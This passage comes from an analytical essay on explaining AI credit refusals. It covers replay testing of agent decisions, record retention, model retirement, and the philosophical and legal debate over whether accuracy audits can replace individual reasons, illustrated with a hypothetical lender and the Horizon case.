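The kind of comparison Canale and Soulis make can avoid both problems. If the tester keeps the first irrelevant step unchanged and redraws everything after it, the average outcome is 0.5. Redrawing that step too also gives 0.5, so its measured effect is correctly zero. For the retrieval, the two averages are 0.95 and 0.5, a difference of 0.45. The lender can make this comparison without the original random draws, but the result then describes what usually happens from that point, not exactly what happened in the original run.

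Once an altered run takes a different path, comparing it with the original step by step soon becomes meaningless. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the first action that a web-browsing agent had chosen. The original and altered runs then chose the same next action only 28% of the time. A test should therefore compare final decisions, over enough runs to estimate a rate. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this and reports a distribution of outcomes with confidence intervals.

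### When the supplier holds the evidence

Replaying a decision requires the model, which the lender may not have. Piernot and Jankov write that whoever must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The lender, its software supplier, a cloud company and the model's developer may each hold part of that evidence. Mahale notes the same mismatch in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, where the supplier usually knows more about the system's internals than the organisation that must give the explanation.

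The Act's retention periods make this worse. Once the postponed rules apply, suppliers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. Suppliers and users each have to keep only the logs under their control, so no single organisation has to hold the whole sequence. Banks and other financial institutions instead follow the record-keeping rules of financial law, which were not written for AI agents.

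A company can also retire a model before the record of a decision expires. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated 19 February 2025 that the company retired a year later. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would withdraw Claude Opus 4.5 from its own service on 22 January 2027. A US lender must keep its records of a refusal for 25 months, so it could still have a complete file long after it can no longer rerun the decision.

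Retiring a model doesn't necessarily destroy it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex, but that it has committed to preserving their weights. The evidence may therefore still exist where the lender can't use it.

The safest solution is to run the altered replays before sending the refusal letter, while the model is still available, and store the results with the record. A lender could also require its supplier to replay old decisions on request, or use an open-weight model and keep its own copy. When several companies are involved, Mahale recommends a shared identifier for each decision and a document listing who holds each part of the record.

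### Whether the sequence of events is enough

Replaying a multi-step agent's decision can be difficult or impossible, so one could argue that the only explanation worth filing is a reconstructed sequence of inputs, calls and approvals. This record doesn't require the model's weights, remains available after the model is retired, and consists of events that other people can check.

Research on agents gives this position some support. *From Features to Actions* (2026) found that feature attributions gave stable rankings for single predictions but could not reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs. Reviews of the recorded steps did locate the failures, showing, for instance, that agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

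*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning such records into explanations for ordinary users. The method divides a task into requirements, then compares what the agent acted on with the evidence in the record. If the lender's agent treated "no earlier loan" as established without opening the list of past loans, the explanation would flag the missing evidence. Human and AI judges both rated these explanations as more faithful than those from a language model simply asked to explain the record. The ratings measured faithfulness to the recorded events, not to the computation inside the model.

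That difference matters because people and models are bad at finding causes by reading a sequence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that on one benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Some higher scores on other tests are misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests, but does little better than chance on failures whose decisive step researchers could confirm by replay. In their own test, 13 recent models read 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each. The best model's proposals raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but there were five runs that no model could repair.

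A decision record can settle a dispute about facts or authority. If a credit agency reported 91% utilisation instead of 19%, the policy was out of date, or nobody with the right authority approved the refusal, the record shows it, and the applicant can complain without knowing anything about the model. In such cases, the record is better evidence than an attribution score or the agent's own account.

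The sequence of tool calls can't settle a dispute about how the model used correctly recorded facts. An applicant who suspects that the postcode mattered would learn from the record only that the agent had seen it. The sequence also doesn't contain the principal reasons that a US lender must give a refused applicant. So the lender should file the sequence with the results of its altered replays. If it can no longer run the model, it should state that it has not tested the reason it gave.

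## Whether testing the whole model can replace reasons

Keeping records and rerunning disputed applications costs money, and the lender may still end up with reasons it can't vouch for. Several philosophers and legal scholars think that testing the whole model thoroughly would protect people better than promising to explain each decision. Buijsman (2026) argues against their position in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarizing it as the view that people may use a system for high-stakes decisions without understanding it if it is reliable enough.

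### The case for dropping individual reasons

The argument starts from the poor record of post-hoc explanations. Attribution methods often disagree, and language models leave out things that influenced them when they explain their answers. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) calls such explanations "fool's gold" and compares the software that produces them to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk sees that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason, without knowing whether the judge cares about diplomas.

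A false reason like this can do more harm than giving no reason. The prisoner may spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference, and lawyers may campaign against a rule the judge never applied. Shanklin and colleagues warn that in medicine, an unfaithful explanation can lead a doctor to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

On this view, accuracy protects people better than explanations do. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that patients suffer when hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and an opaque model misses five of them while an explainable one misses 15. Choosing the explainable model would leave ten more people undiagnosed.

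Durán and Jongsma made a similar argument in 2021, but they require more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs might score well and still fail their standard, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Krishnan argued in 2020 that companies can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, without explaining the model.

Human decision-makers also give unreliable reasons, so demanding more of a machine can look like a double standard. Judges may not know what actually led to their rulings, and doctors have long used treatments that nobody could fully explain.

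Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, conclude that in most cases people have no right to one. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision about one person was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. But nobody can tell in advance which cases those are. Their rarity is a good reason not to send everyone a detailed explanation, but a weaker reason not to let people request one.

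### What would take the place of reasons

Babic and Cohen accept much of this criticism without giving up on individual reasons. Like Rudin, they favour simple models that people can follow, but would allow an opaque model where there is evidence that it suits the task better. They reject a general ban on opaque models because it could hold back innovation and simple models may be less accurate on images or genetic data. For organ allocation and criminal justice, though, they would accept some loss of accuracy. That loss may be small, since on records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program.

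*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) goes further, arguing that people can trust a model nobody can explain, provided it is reliable and justifiable. Doctors similarly trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Instead of an explanation, the paper would give people a justification, which is a moral argument that the system distributes benefits and harms acceptably. People have to make this argument themselves rather than have software generate it.

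Their proposal relies on a distinction between motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. They illustrate it with Tom, who is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 patients are all white, in their fifties and in poor health. The other 50, including Tom, are black, in their twenties and in good health. The hospital could try to justify Tom's place by his need, his chances of surviving surgery and the years he would gain, but it is hard to see how it could succeed. If a fair lottery had set the order, the hospital might defend the procedure instead, although Babic and colleagues think a lottery would normally be a bad way to allocate kidneys.

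They leave open exactly when an organisation owes someone a justification. They would not expect one for each prediction in high-speed share trading, but they think decisions about scarce medical care probably require one. For cases between these extremes, people might have to apply for a justification. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for Canada, sets similar thresholds for explanations. It requires a local explanation for every decision at the higher two of its four risk levels, but only for contested decisions at the lower two.

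A justification can be honest and still not help the person who receives it. Under rule T, the invented lender refused the applicant whose utilisation was 78%. The lender could argue that it is reasonable to refuse people with utilisation that high. That might be a good normative reason, but the applicant could pay off the card and be refused again.

Babic and Cohen made this objection themselves in 2023, in reply to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the data. They imagined two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but says it was because the gap between them had grown, the follower will misjudge what the leader does next and may crash. The 2026 proposal avoids the deception because it doesn't present a justification as the model's actual reason, but it still doesn't give applicants the information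 they need to plan.

Another of the 2026 examples counts against the proposal. Babic and colleagues describe an algorithm for allocating kidneys that is fair and transparent, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee trust in it. But if only two patients in 1,000 drove such a car, the distribution of kidneys would hardly change, and checking it probably wouldn't reveal the flaw. The two patients would need to know how the algorithm had treated them.

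### Accurate on average, wrong about one person

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that accuracy across a population is not enough to justify a serious judgement about one person. In its example, a model accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job, and an employer treats a prediction of a short stay as evidence that an applicant lacks diligence. People also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so the prediction can be accurate without measuring diligence.

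They also point out that employers mostly observe the performance of people they hired. Similarly, the lender learns which of its 800 accepted applicants repay, but not which of the 200 it refused would have repaid. Its accuracy figures are therefore based on the accepted applicants, who have the least reason to complain.

The British Post Office relied on averages in a court case about Horizon, the accounting software in its branches. Horizon was not an AI model, but the reasoning would be the same for one. Hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, said that bugs had created false shortfalls in their accounts. Dawson's *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again* reproduces a calculation of how likely this was by the Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden. Horizon had produced about three million monthly branch accounts, so a bug that had occurred 16 times had about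 a 16 in 3 million chance of affecting a given branch in a given month. Worden concluded that the sub-postmasters could not credibly blame bugs unless Horizon contained something like 50,000 of them.

The judge rejected this reasoning because the claimants were not a random sample. They had come forward because they believed bugs had affected them. Dawson compares the calculation to arguing that a murder defendant is probably innocent because very few people commit murder. The count of known bugs was also a poor guide to the actual number, since one Horizon bug went undiscovered for five years and its effects looked like human error.

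The lender could make the same mistake with complaints. Suppose it attaches the wrong credit report to ten of 10,000 refused applications, an error rate of 0.1%. If eight of those ten applicants complain, along with 32 whose reports are in fact their own, then 20% of the complaints are correct. The lender can't use its low error rate to dismiss the complaints, and it can't accept them all, so someone has to check the 40 files to find out which complaints are correct.

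### People who work with the model

Buijsman argues that the case for relying on accuracy alone fails even if only results matter, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without AI help and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

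People can also rely on a system too much. In an experiment with 181 recruiters, those helped by an 85% accurate system made worse choices than those helped by a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. The model's accuracy alone would not have predicted either result.

These studies are weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have done little or nothing to improve how well people use AI. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have done better, but in only a few studies.

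Buijsman's procedural argument doesn't depend on reasons producing better results. People have an interest in being heard and in shaping their own lives, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes as a right to informed self-advocacy. Someone who knows the rules can plan around them and challenge a mistake. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases helps people object to the system as a whole, but not to the reasoning in their own case, which can be wrong even when the system is acceptable overall.

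Current explanations of complex models often fall short, so Buijsman would change what the models do instead of banning them. At a health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues, software pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines the rest without AI help, so a person can explain every rejection. Similarly, a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, only suggests which tests to run. Doctors make the diagnosis and can explain it from the test results.

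The lender could let its model approve loans and send everyone else to a loan officer who doesn't see the score. This is the most practical of the proposals, because it gives refused applicants an actual reason without requiring anyone to explain the model. But the lender would have to review at least 200 applications by hand, and the officer would know that the model had not approved them. The officer's reasons would also have the weaknesses that critics of explanation have pointed out in human reasons.

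### What cross-examination and appeal add

Babic and colleagues use appeal courts to argue that actual motives matter less than people think. A US appeal judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made a legal error. The appeal judge upholds the decision if the stated reasons are sound, without investigating whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, secretly favoured the police.

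But an appeal comes after a trial in which both sides could challenge the evidence, whereas a lender refuses a loan without one. If the lender's file wrongly recorded an applicant's utilisation as 91%, a reviewer who accepted the recorded facts and checked only the reasoning would uphold the refusal. Motives also matter in some cases, and Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. US credit law already goes further, since the court in *Fischl* compared the lender's notice with the lender's actual objection.

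The Horizon trial shows how questioning an expert can expose a flaw in his reasoning. Worden had written out his calculation, so the claimants' barrister could attack its assumption that the claimants were a random group. The barrister supposed that one person in 500,000 was called Penny Black. The chance of finding one at a party of 50 people is then about 1 in 10,000, but it is far higher if the host invited only people with that name. Worden agreed that knowing how the guests were chosen "changes the whole ball game", though he denied that this affected his analysis of Horizon. He never withdrew the calculation, but the judge could see what was wrong with it.

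Human reasons are useful even when they reveal little about motives, because other people can test them. Lawyers can question a witness, compare a judge's reasons across cases and appeal against a legal mistake. A feature score can't be tested in these ways unless someone has the model and the case file. An auditor who has both can change one fact and rerun the decision, which isn't possible with a judge.

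Babic and Cohen make a related point about fairness between people and machines. It would be unreasonable to require judges to report motives they can't know, but anyone can find a simple model's reasons by reading its rules. People's inability to know some of their own motives is therefore a poor excuse for a lender to withhold reasons it could find.

### Matching the evidence to the purpose

Whether evidence about the whole model is enough depends on what someone wants to do with it:

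| Purpose | Example at the lender | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a model for use | Deciding whether a new model should replace the old one | Error rates on new applicants, overall and by group |
| Detect systematic bias | Checking whether postcodes affect refusals | Results for many pairs of applications that differ only in postcode |
| Find a faulty component | Investigating a rise in refusals after a software update | Results for many applications with the old and new component |
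| Contest a refusal | Asking whether an older credit file would have led to approval | That application, rerun with an older file |
| Correct data | Disputing a recorded utilisation of 91% | The stored report and the credit agency's own copy |
| Assign fault | Finding out who turned 19% into 91% | A record of who supplied, changed and approved the figure |

For the first three purposes, evidence about many cases is enough, and for bias it is often better than individual reasons. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who justifies harsh sentences for black defendants by their lack of remorse, but never applies that standard to white defendants. Each sentence might look reasonable by itself, and only a comparison across cases would reveal the discrimination.

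*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes the kinds of audit that can supply this evidence. An internal team or an outside auditor can audit a system before or after it goes into use. Audits can examine the model, the product built around it, or the way the organisation governs it. To approve a new model, the lender needs an audit before release, followed by checks on real applications. An auditor can often test for bias with black-box access, which means submitting inputs and observing outputs. Finding a faulty component may require white-box access to the model's parameters and the source code.

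Auditors can also use invented user accounts or, for a more realistic picture, ask real users to donate their data. The auditor's independence matters in every case, because an organisation that audits itself may have a conflict of interest. Diakopoulos also stresses that an audit only produces information, which other people have to act on.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, in which an institution would state the exact claim it makes about people, the evidence for that claim and the uses the evidence supports. If the evidence proved inadequate, the institution might have to restrict the system's use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider affected decisions.

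To reconsider decisions, an institution has to check individual files. Suppose an audit finds that a lender's import software misread 3% of credit reports. That justifies repairing the software, but the lender still has to check each refused applicant's report to learn whose application to reconsider.
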